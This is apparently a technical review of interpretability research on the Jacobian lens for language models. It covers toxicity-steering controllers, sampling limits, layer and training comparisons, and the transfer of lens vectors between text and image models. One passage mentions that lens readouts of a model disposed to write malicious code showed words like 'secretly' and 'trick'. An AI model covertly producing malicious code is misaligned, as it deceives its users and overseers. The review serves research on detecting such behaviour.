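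The researchers next tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B on prompts unlike the reference prompts. In one test, the controller had to follow a path taken from a code prompt while the model processed Japanese text, and another test used adversarial prompts. The first-order predictions became less accurate and the bound loosened, but the measured deviation from the path remained stable.

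A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose an activation is a single number, each layer passes deviations on unchanged (A = 1), and the controller removes half of each deviation (K = 0.5). Suppose also that the first-order prediction is wrong by 0.1 at every layer, alternately too high and too low. The size of the deviation settles at about 0.067 because successive errors partly cancel.

A worst-case bound must allow for errors that don't cancel, so it is the sum 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ..., which equals 0.2. Suppose one unusual prompt has an error of 0.3 at one layer, and we use 0.3 as the worst case everywhere. The bound rises to 0.6, but the deviation for the other prompts is still 0.067.

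The controller also makes the Jacobians look more accurate than they are, because it keeps measuring the deviation and correcting for it. Errors of 0.1 in the same direction at 30 layers would add up to 3 without these corrections, but with them the deviation never exceeds 0.2.

Stable tracking on Japanese and code is therefore good evidence that the controller works, but weaker evidence that a Jacobian computed on one kind of text predicts effects on another. The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by one matrix and has no such feedback to correct the result, so the growth of first-order errors on unfamiliar prompts is more relevant to it.

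### Large steps

Skifstad and colleagues compared the Jacobian-based controller with a simpler PID controller to see what the Jacobians contribute when steering models away from toxic text. The PID controller doesn't use Jacobians but responds to the same kind of error signal. A number λ set the targets for both controllers, and is a multiple of the average difference between activations for non-toxic and toxic prompts.

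At λ = 2, the PID controller usually made the text incoherent, whereas the Jacobian-based one could go to 2.5 with much less damage. Skifstad and colleagues take this as evidence that Jacobians help most with extreme targets. However, the two controllers steer by different amounts at the same λ. At λ = 1 in Gemma-2-2B, for example, 4.5% of outputs were toxic with the PID controller and 12.4% with the Jacobian-based one. A fairer comparison uses settings that leave similar amounts of toxicity.

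| Toxic outputs; share of word pairs that are distinct | Unsteered | PID controller, λ = 1.5 | Jacobian-based controller, λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44%; 0.66 | 1.0%; 0.40 | 0.8%; 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33%; 0.62 | 0.4%; 0.58 | 1.0%; 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 32%; 0.63 | 1.2%; 0.33 | 2.0%; 0.59 |

A low share of distinct word pairs is a sign of repetitive text. On this measure, the Jacobians helped a lot in Qwen, somewhat in Llama and not at all in Gemma. So they can carry useful information about large changes, but the benefit depends on the model.

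In another test, Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and church at the same time. As λ rose from 0.5 to 2.5 in equal steps, the share of stories about football went from 14% to 61%, 81%, 88% and 90%. The first step added 47 percentage points and the last added only 2. Since a share can't exceed 100%, some flattening would happen even if the activations responded linearly. We therefore can't judge from success rates whether a Jacobian predicts large changes accurately. The same applies to Gurnee and colleagues' swaps in Claude, which worked more often at double strength.

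A direct test compares the predicted change in a later activation with the actual change. For a smooth function, halving a small step should cut the error to about a quarter. For larger steps, the error can depend heavily on the step's sign. The slope of the Swish function at x = 2 is 1.091, so it predicts a change of 2.18 for a step of 2 in either direction. The output actually changes by 2.17 when x rises to 4, an error of less than 1%, but by only 1.76 when x falls to 0, an error of 24%.

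An estimate of L based only on the upward step would be almost 30 times smaller than one based on the downward step. Accuracy measured when adding a concept therefore may not hold when removing it.

For an averaged Jacobian, it also helps to separate errors caused by curvature from errors caused by differences between contexts. For f(x, y) = (x + y², y), increasing y from 1 to 2 raises the first output by 3. The Jacobian at y = 1 predicts an increase of 2, so curvature causes an error of 1. The average of the Jacobians at y = 1 and y = −1 predicts no change in the first output, which adds an error of 2. A smaller step would reduce the relative error from curvature but not the relative error from averaging.

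### What a thousand prompts can miss

A short calculation, which is illustrative and doesn't come from any of these studies, puts a limit on what convergence can establish. Suppose a mechanism is active in 1 prompt out of 10,000. The probability that it is absent from 1,000 independent prompts is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Splitting the sample in half doesn't reveal that a mechanism is missing from the whole sample. Both halves also lack the mechanism, and they can still agree almost perfectly.

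A sample would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including the mechanism at least once. The Inkling lens took almost nine minutes per passage on eight H200 processors, so 30,000 passages would take about six months on the same hardware.

Even a huge sample wouldn't make a mechanism that is active on one prompt in 10,000 visible in the average. If the mechanism appears in the sample at that rate, averaging divides its effect by 10,000, which could easily make it smaller than the sampling error. If it happens to appear once in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the average gives it ten times its proper weight.

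A lens may still help with rare behaviour when that behaviour uses common directions. Gurnee and colleagues saw "secretly" and "trick" in the readouts of a model disposed to write malicious code. Both are ordinary words, so ordinary text can be enough to estimate their vectors. The average is likely to miss a rare way of responding to a direction, such as a rule that applies only after an unusual phrase. To study such a rule, researchers need to collect prompts that trigger it and analyse their Jacobians separately.

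### A checking procedure

Four checks would cover these questions for a new lens:

1. Split the passages into two random halves, keeping passages from the same document together, and compute a lens from each. Subtract the identity and compare the matrices directly, both as a whole and for each direction that later experiments will use. The average of two equal halves is the full lens, so this adds almost no computation.

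2. Compute separate lenses for prose, code, conversations, several languages and long documents, with the same number of tokens for each. Compare the differences between corpora with the differences between random halves of one corpus. If they are about the same size, the sample gives no evidence that the choice of corpus matters. Then test each lens on texts from the other corpora, and report any collection of rare cases separately.

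3. On new prompts, add steps in both directions, from very small ones up to the largest used for steering. Plot the actual change in the later activation beside the predictions of the prompt's own Jacobian and the averaged one. The errors should include mistakes in both the size and the direction of the change.

4. For each important direction, report how much the individual responses vary as well as their average. The median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of their lengths would show whether a few prompts dominate. The same percentiles of their cosines with the average response would show how many prompts respond differently or in the opposite way. Jacobian-vector products are enough for this, so researchers can use far more prompts than they could afford for full matrices.

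## Checking the result across layers, training and models

Even if a lens holds up on new passages and larger steps, it describes only one layer of one trained model. To compare it with a lens from another layer, checkpoint or model, researchers usually compare the angles between vectors within each lens. For example, they check whether the J-lens vector for "dog" is closer to the vector for "puppy" than to the vector for "car" in both lenses. Those angles depend on the coordinates the model uses for its activations.

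### Which angles belong to the model

Suppose the J-lens vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), at 90 degrees to each other. If we replace every activation (a, b) with (a, b − a) and change the next layer's weights to undo this, the model computes the same function, but the J-lens vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), at 45 degrees. An activation of (3, 5) becomes (3, 2), and the scores for "cat" and "dog" are still 3 and 5.

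If every such rewriting were possible, the angles would be arbitrary. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow argue that normalisation rules out most of these rewritings. Each block divides an activation by its size before using it, which interferes with undoing the change.

In the example, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) already have length 1. In the new coordinates they are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which become (0.71, −0.71) and (0, 1) when divided by their lengths. Only one matrix converts these back to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it fails on a third activation, (1, 1). The original model divides (1, 1) by its length to get (0.71, 0.71). In the new coordinates, (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), which already has length 1, and the matrix turns it into (1.41, 1). The next layer therefore receives a vector with the wrong length and direction.

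Rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale avoid this problem because they multiply every length by the same factor. Murphy and Brostow prove that no other linear change works when the model normalises by root-mean-square size. Layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the activation's entries, permits one more kind of change, but that change does not affect the angles between J-lens vectors. For these architectures, the proof resolves Yao and colleagues' question of which coordinate changes merely redescribe a representation.

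The argument applies to each model separately. It implies that the angles in two models are meaningful enough to compare, but gives no reason to expect them to match.

### Early, middle and late layers

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to compare the J-lens vectors at different layers of a Claude model. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short final one. Four other measurements changed at about the same depths.

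| Measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Rises steeply |
| How sharply the readout peaks on a few words | Hardly at all | More sharply | Less sharply again |
| How often the same word stays on top at nearby positions | About chance | Well above chance | Falls towards chance |
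| How many dimensions the J-lens vectors occupy | Few | Most of the residual stream | Slightly more |

Gurnee and colleagues place the middle band between about layer 38 and layer 92, and claim that the J-space acts as a workspace only there. They warn that the change is more gradual in some models, and that plotting only some layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

Some similarity between neighbouring layers is unavoidable. At a single input, the Jacobian from layer 40 to the output is the Jacobian from layer 41 to the output multiplied by the Jacobian from layer 40 to layer 41, so the two share nearly all their computation. High CKA within a block of layers is therefore less informative than a sudden fall at its edge.

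CKA can't detect a rotation between layers, just as it can't detect one between samples. If the matrix of J-lens vectors has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the table of inner products between words that CKA uses is UΣ²Uᵀ, which doesn't contain the input directions in V.

An unfinished forum analysis of Gemma-4-31B compared layers on both the output side, using UΣ²Uᵀ, and the input side, using VΣ²Vᵀ, which describes the directions each layer's lens responds to. Both comparisons gave broadly the same three blocks of layers, with the first boundary at layer 25. They differed mainly near the start of the model.

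The analysis also casts doubt on the early block. Each of the block's strongest directions has a tiny effect on a very large number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the analyst's sample of text. The analyst concludes that the early layers look alike only because the method counts these tiny effects as influence, and suspects that the same is true of Claude's early layers.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that, because all these measurements come from the lens, an early block without meaningful words could mean either that the layers hold no such content or that the lens fails to find it. Their experiment with blended country names is better evidence for a real change, because the sharp switch in the raw activation also began at around layer 38, but it covers only one kind of word.

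The layers of one model share a residual stream, so researchers can also compare their vectors directly. They could take the cosine between the "France" vectors at layers 50 and 70, or steer at layer 70 with the vector from layer 50. If the cosine were high and the steering worked, "France" would have a stable direction through the middle of the model. The CKA result is compatible with either a stable direction or one that rotates at every layer.

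### Changes during training

A language model first learns to predict text (pretraining), and developers then train it to behave as an assistant (post-training). Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model, which had only been pretrained, with its post-trained version. They describe the main difference as the J-space acquiring the Assistant's "point of view".

In the post-trained model, the readout contained words for the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, while the model was still reading the user's message. The readout also contained words that seemed to comment on the model's own behaviour. "Fictional" appeared when the model played a character other than Claude, "BUT" when the researchers began its answer with words that went against its preferences, and "damn" when it was told to suppress a thought and failed.

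These changes in which words are active don't require any change in the J-lens vectors. If post-training made the model add more of the "fictional" direction during role play, the readout would change even if that direction and everything downstream stayed the same. To find out whether the geometry changed, researchers would have to compute a lens for each version of the model and compare the vectors word by word.

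At least some of the J-space's function can exist before post-training. In the informal tests of small models, editing the lens content changed the answers of a model that had only been pretrained. The model couldn't report that content, which is consistent with post-training adding the ability to report.

The comparison of untrained and trained OLMo lenses implies that training produces nearly everything beyond the identity, but it does not show when in pretraining this structure forms.

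In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) tracked a related quantity during training, which is how much attention each word in a text receives from a whole model. They compared this attention profile at 28 checkpoints of Pythia-410M with the average profile of four finished models from other families, using the same 60 passages.

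The correlation rose from near zero at the start of training to 0.84 at the end. The rise began only after the model had become better at prediction than a simple table of word-pair frequencies. Most of it had happened by step 8,000 of 143,000, while the model's predictions were still improving.

This profile describes which words matter but doesn't identify the directions that represent them, so the J-space could form earlier or later. The result also comes from one model and one training run. The published OLMo lenses span several stages of training and would allow a more direct test, preferably one that subtracts the identity and repeats the swaps at each stage.

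### One rotation between language models

Murphy and Brostow compared 23 base models, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters, from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3). They use "J-space" to mean the geometry of the J-lens vectors themselves, not the union of cones that Gurnee and colleagues describe.

One test used CKA to compare models by the cosines between their J-lens vectors for 1,456 English words that were single tokens in every model. The average CKA over 207 pairs of models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the model's depth. With the words shuffled, the average was 0.002.

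The similarity increased with model size, but mostly below a billion parameters. Gemma 3 models agreed less with the others, at 0.66–0.71.

The unembedding vectors alone gave a CKA of 0.64 between model families. The J-lens vectors, which are the unembeddings pulled back through the model, were less similar than this at the first layer and more similar only at deeper layers. This matches the finding that the lens works poorly in early layers.

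A high CKA suggests that one model's vectors might be a rotated copy of another's. To test this, Murphy and Brostow took the J-lens vectors of 6,000 words from a source model and a receiving model, centred them, and stacked them as the rows of matrices X and Y. The rotation that fits best is

R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX

Without Σ, the map cannot stretch any direction, though it can include reflections. If the models' activations differ in size, R applies only to the subspace that fits in both.

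The researchers then rotated the vectors of 300 other words into the receiving model and used them to steer it. None of these words shared a stem with the 6,000 used to fit the rotation, so it couldn't succeed by memorising its examples.

The rotated vectors promoted the intended words about as well as the receiver's own vectors did. Halfway through the layers, the intended word ranked first among 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the receiver's own vectors. A linear map fitted by ridge regression, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate, reached 91.7%.

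Murphy and Brostow put more weight on the side effects. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by more than it raises that of "carburetor". For each word, they compared how the rotated vector and the receiver's own vector affected 2,499 other words.

| Map between models | Rank correlation of side effects at 53% depth | At 87% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
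| Rotation after rescaling each model's own axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map between unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

(The unembedding map's score compares its vectors with the receiver's own unembedding vectors.)

Their headline result, that a rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering, is the ratio of two correlations, 0.72 and 0.78. It does not mean that the rotated vector has 92% of the intended effect. Squaring the correlations before dividing gives 85% instead. The rescaled rotation is more informative because it shows that most of the gap between the rotation and the best linear map comes from unequal stretching along each model's own axes.

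Transfer between language models is not particular to J-lens vectors. When the researchers built each word's vector from average activations instead of Jacobians, the vectors transferred at least as well, with a correlation of 0.81 using a rotation and 0.89 using the best linear map.

A more direct test of the claim that models "converge" in how they act on representations is to steer two models towards the same word, each with its own J-lens vector, and compare the side effects. The correlation was far above chance but only 0.44–0.51, compared with 0.62–0.68 for activation vectors.

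This is lower than the figures for rotated vectors because those figures come from comparing two vectors inside the same receiver. Both vectors pass through the same later layers, so any peculiarities of the receiver affect them equally. The transfer test therefore shows that a rotated vector points close to the right direction, but not that the two models respond to that direction in the same way.

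### Images, video and where agreement ends

Murphy and Brostow next rotated vectors from language models into models that process images. One of these, Qwen3-VL, answers questions about pictures, which it divides into small patches. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained only on text. When they rotated this difference and added it to the patches of a dog photograph, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant.

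When only one half of a picture made of two side-by-side photographs was steered, the smallest Qwen3-VL model named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. With whole photographs, it named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when steered with its own vectors. It also named the new object in 26% of tests on plain grey images, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the picture's content.

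Qwen3-VL was trained on paired images and text, which could have aligned its visual directions with words. Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested 19 image classifiers that were trained, without any text, to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They treated each category as a word and computed its J-lens vector from the classifier's output weights.

Rotations worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of classifier and language model, but their effects were much weaker than those of a model's own vectors. A language model's vector raised the log odds of the classifier's right category by 3.10, which is 23% of the 13.5 increase from the classifier's own vector. The figure was 20% in the other direction. The gap is far larger when measured in odds, since an increase of 3.10 in log odds multiplies the odds by about 22 and an increase of 13.5 multiplies them by about 730,000.

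The best linear map did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%, so restricting the map to rotations isn't the main limit. About two-thirds of the increase went to related categories. The intended category rose more than every closely related category in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The structure these models share is therefore mostly about broad kinds of object.

Agreement disappeared in some image models that don't learn to produce categories or words. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from unlabelled images, so they have no outputs that correspond to words. Murphy and Brostow trained a linear classifier on top of each model and computed J-lens vectors from that classifier.

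Each score measures how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours the image model shares with language models, adjusted so that chance is 0. The J-lens vectors scored 0.140, lower than the 0.174 they scored after the image model's layers were randomised. Activations from the same models scored 0.215. The models therefore arrange pictures of objects somewhat as language models arrange words, but this arrangement isn't visible in how their activations affect the added classifier.

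CLIP and SigLIP 2 learn to match images with captions, and each has separate parts for images and text. Their J-lens vectors resembled those of language models, but randomising the whole image part left the similarity about the same, so it came from the text part.

Murphy and Brostow conclude that alignment requires training all the way to a meaningful output, but one of their own results complicates this. V-JEPA 2 learns from unlabelled video, and its developers kept it fixed while they trained a classifier with four attention layers on top of it. Its J-lens vectors agreed with those of ordinary video classifiers as strongly as those classifiers' vectors agreed with each other. So a sufficiently elaborate classifier may be enough, even if the rest of the model never learned any labels.

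### What else could make models agree

The models learn from overlapping text, assign scores to the same words, and use architectures that carry activations past every layer unchanged. Any of these shared features could make their J-lens vectors similar, so agreement between models is weaker evidence of stable structure than it would otherwise be. Murphy and Brostow tested several of these explanations.

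| What they compared between families | CKA |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors in late layers | 0.78 |
| The same, after removing similarity predictable from word statistics | 0.72 |
| Unembedding vectors alone | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors after re-initialising every layer but keeping the trained unembedding | 0.57 |
| What remains of the J-lens similarities after removing those of the unembedding | 0.54 |
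| J-lens vectors with shuffled words | 0.002 |

The re-initialised models are the most useful control for the residual stream. Random layers change activations little, so the J-lens vectors stay close to the trained unembedding vectors and agree at 0.57 even without trained layers. The right baseline for 0.78 is therefore 0.57 or 0.64, not zero. Trained layers also add agreement, since the similarities that the unembedding can't predict still match at 0.54.

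To control for word statistics, the researchers removed the similarities that could be predicted from how often words occur together in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and from GloVe, an older set of word vectors built from such counts. The agreement fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. But the models learned from far more text, and may share finer statistics that neither source captures.

Co-occurrence statistics account for more in the steering experiments. Rotated GloVe vectors made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 51% of tests, compared with 74% for J-lens vectors with the same number of dimensions. Simple co-occurrence counts can therefore produce much of the effect without any Jacobian.

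Angles give equal weight to directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so Murphy and Brostow also measured how the scores of different words rise and fall together over real text. Rewriting the coordinates doesn't change the scores, so it doesn't change this measure either. With this measure, agreement between families rose to 0.91. It fell to 0.58 when the researchers kept the real activations but replaced the averaged Jacobian with the identity, and to 0.54 with Jacobians from random layers. Of all the controls, this comparison gives the clearest evidence that the trained layers contribute something shared.

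Murphy and Brostow prove that if two models' tables of inner products are proportional, their vectors must be rotated and uniformly rescaled copies of each other. The converse also holds. Similar tables and a good rotation therefore largely measure the same geometry, so the rotation adds little new evidence. Neither explains why independently trained models share that geometry.

One conjecture is that models recover the same relations between concepts because they learn about the same world. A less ambitious explanation is that models trained to make similar predictions must also have similar derivatives.

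### How similar outputs lead to similar Jacobians

Two functions can have nearly the same values but very different slopes. The function 0.01·sin(100x) stays within 0.01 of zero, yet its slope reaches 1 because it oscillates so quickly. If we limit how quickly slopes can change, functions with close outputs also have close Jacobians.

Maiorca and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. They consider the Jacobian J from the initial vector of one token to the vocabulary scores at the same or a later position, and the corresponding Jacobian J′ in a second model. They assume that

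- the two models' scores differ by at most δ, both at the input itself and after any step shorter than R from it, and
- over a step of length r, each model's Jacobian changes by at most M·r.

To estimate a slope, we can take a step of length r in a direction u, measure the change in output and divide by r. The second assumption limits the error in predicting that change from the Jacobian to ½Mr² for each model. The two models' measured changes can differ by at most 2δ, because each endpoint contributes at most δ. Adding these together and dividing by r gives

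‖(J − J′)u‖ ≤ 2δ/r + Mr

The first term is large when the step r is very short, because a small difference in output could then mean a large difference in slope, and the second is large when the step is long, because the slopes can change more over a longer distance. The bound is smallest at r = √(2δ/M), where it equals 2√(2Mδ).

With δ = 0.01 and M = 1, the best step is 0.14 and the bound is about 0.28. This requires R to be larger than 0.14. If the assumptions hold only for steps up to 0.05, the bound is 0.45. For 0.01·sin(100x), M is 100 and the bound is 2.8, which is larger than the slope difference of 1.

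The two models' responses to a unit step in any one direction can differ by at most 0.28. The limit on the difference between the whole Jacobian matrices, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries, is √d times as large, where d is the number of entries in a token's vector. For d = 4,096, this is 64 × 0.28, or about 18. Whether either limit is small depends on the size of the Jacobians.

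The lemma's assumptions are demanding. The models must agree after steps in every direction, including steps to points that don't correspond to any token, where training on text never tests them. The lemma also assumes that both models use the same input vectors, whereas independently trained models have their own vectors for each token. Applying it to two real models would first require matching their input spaces.

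Maiorca and colleagues checked how sensitive the Jacobians of real models are to small random steps. The relative change in the Jacobian was about as large as the relative step. They state that such measurements don't establish a value for M that holds everywhere, and they don't calculate the bound for any real pair.

Their main theorem extends the lemma to a simpler quantity, each token's share of the total influence on the output. This share is the sum of the sizes of the Jacobians from that token to every position it can affect, divided by the total for all tokens. Two models with similar outputs must have similar shares if each prediction depends noticeably on the latest token and the influence of earlier tokens fades with distance.

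This quantity is easier to compare between real models because it needs no common coordinates. Across 16 models, each model's profile of influence over a text correlated on average at 0.77 with the average profile of the other 15. Among 26 pairs of models with the same tokenizer, pairs with closer vocabulary scores had more similar profiles (rank correlation of −0.88 between score difference and profile similarity).

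The theorem predicts this, but the comparison isn't a clean test of it. All but one of the pairs came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Models in the same family share much of their training and design, which could make both their outputs and their influence profiles similar.

Architecture seems to matter less than one might expect. Four Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism, had influence profiles that correlated at 0.42–0.47 with the average attention profile of 67 other models, compared with 0.50 for a small Qwen2.5 model with attention. The Mamba and attention models have little in common internally, but they predict the same kind of text.

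The lemma applies directly to the Jacobian lens at the input. If two models' Jacobians differ by at most 0.28 at every input, their averages over the same inputs also differ by at most 0.28. The two lenses could therefore agree at the input just because the models' outputs agree, so their agreement would be poor evidence of a shared internal organisation.

The lemma doesn't extend to the middle layers, where researchers mostly use the lens. Two models can compute the same output from the same input by different intermediate steps, and the proof doesn't require their intermediate activations to correspond. Similar outputs may still lead to agreement in layers close to the output, because few layers remain in which the models could differ.

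Murphy and Brostow's results from layers further from the output are therefore harder to attribute to similar predictions. In five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, they compared linear maps at 20–33% of the models' depth. Maps between J-lens vectors reproduced the receiver's side effects with a correlation of 0.85–0.86, compared with 0.44–0.48 for maps between unembedding vectors. To separate the two explanations properly, researchers could compare pairs of models whose outputs are equally close but whose training data and architectures differ by varying amounts. If J-space agreement depended only on the difference in outputs, it could be explained without assuming that the models share the same internal structure.
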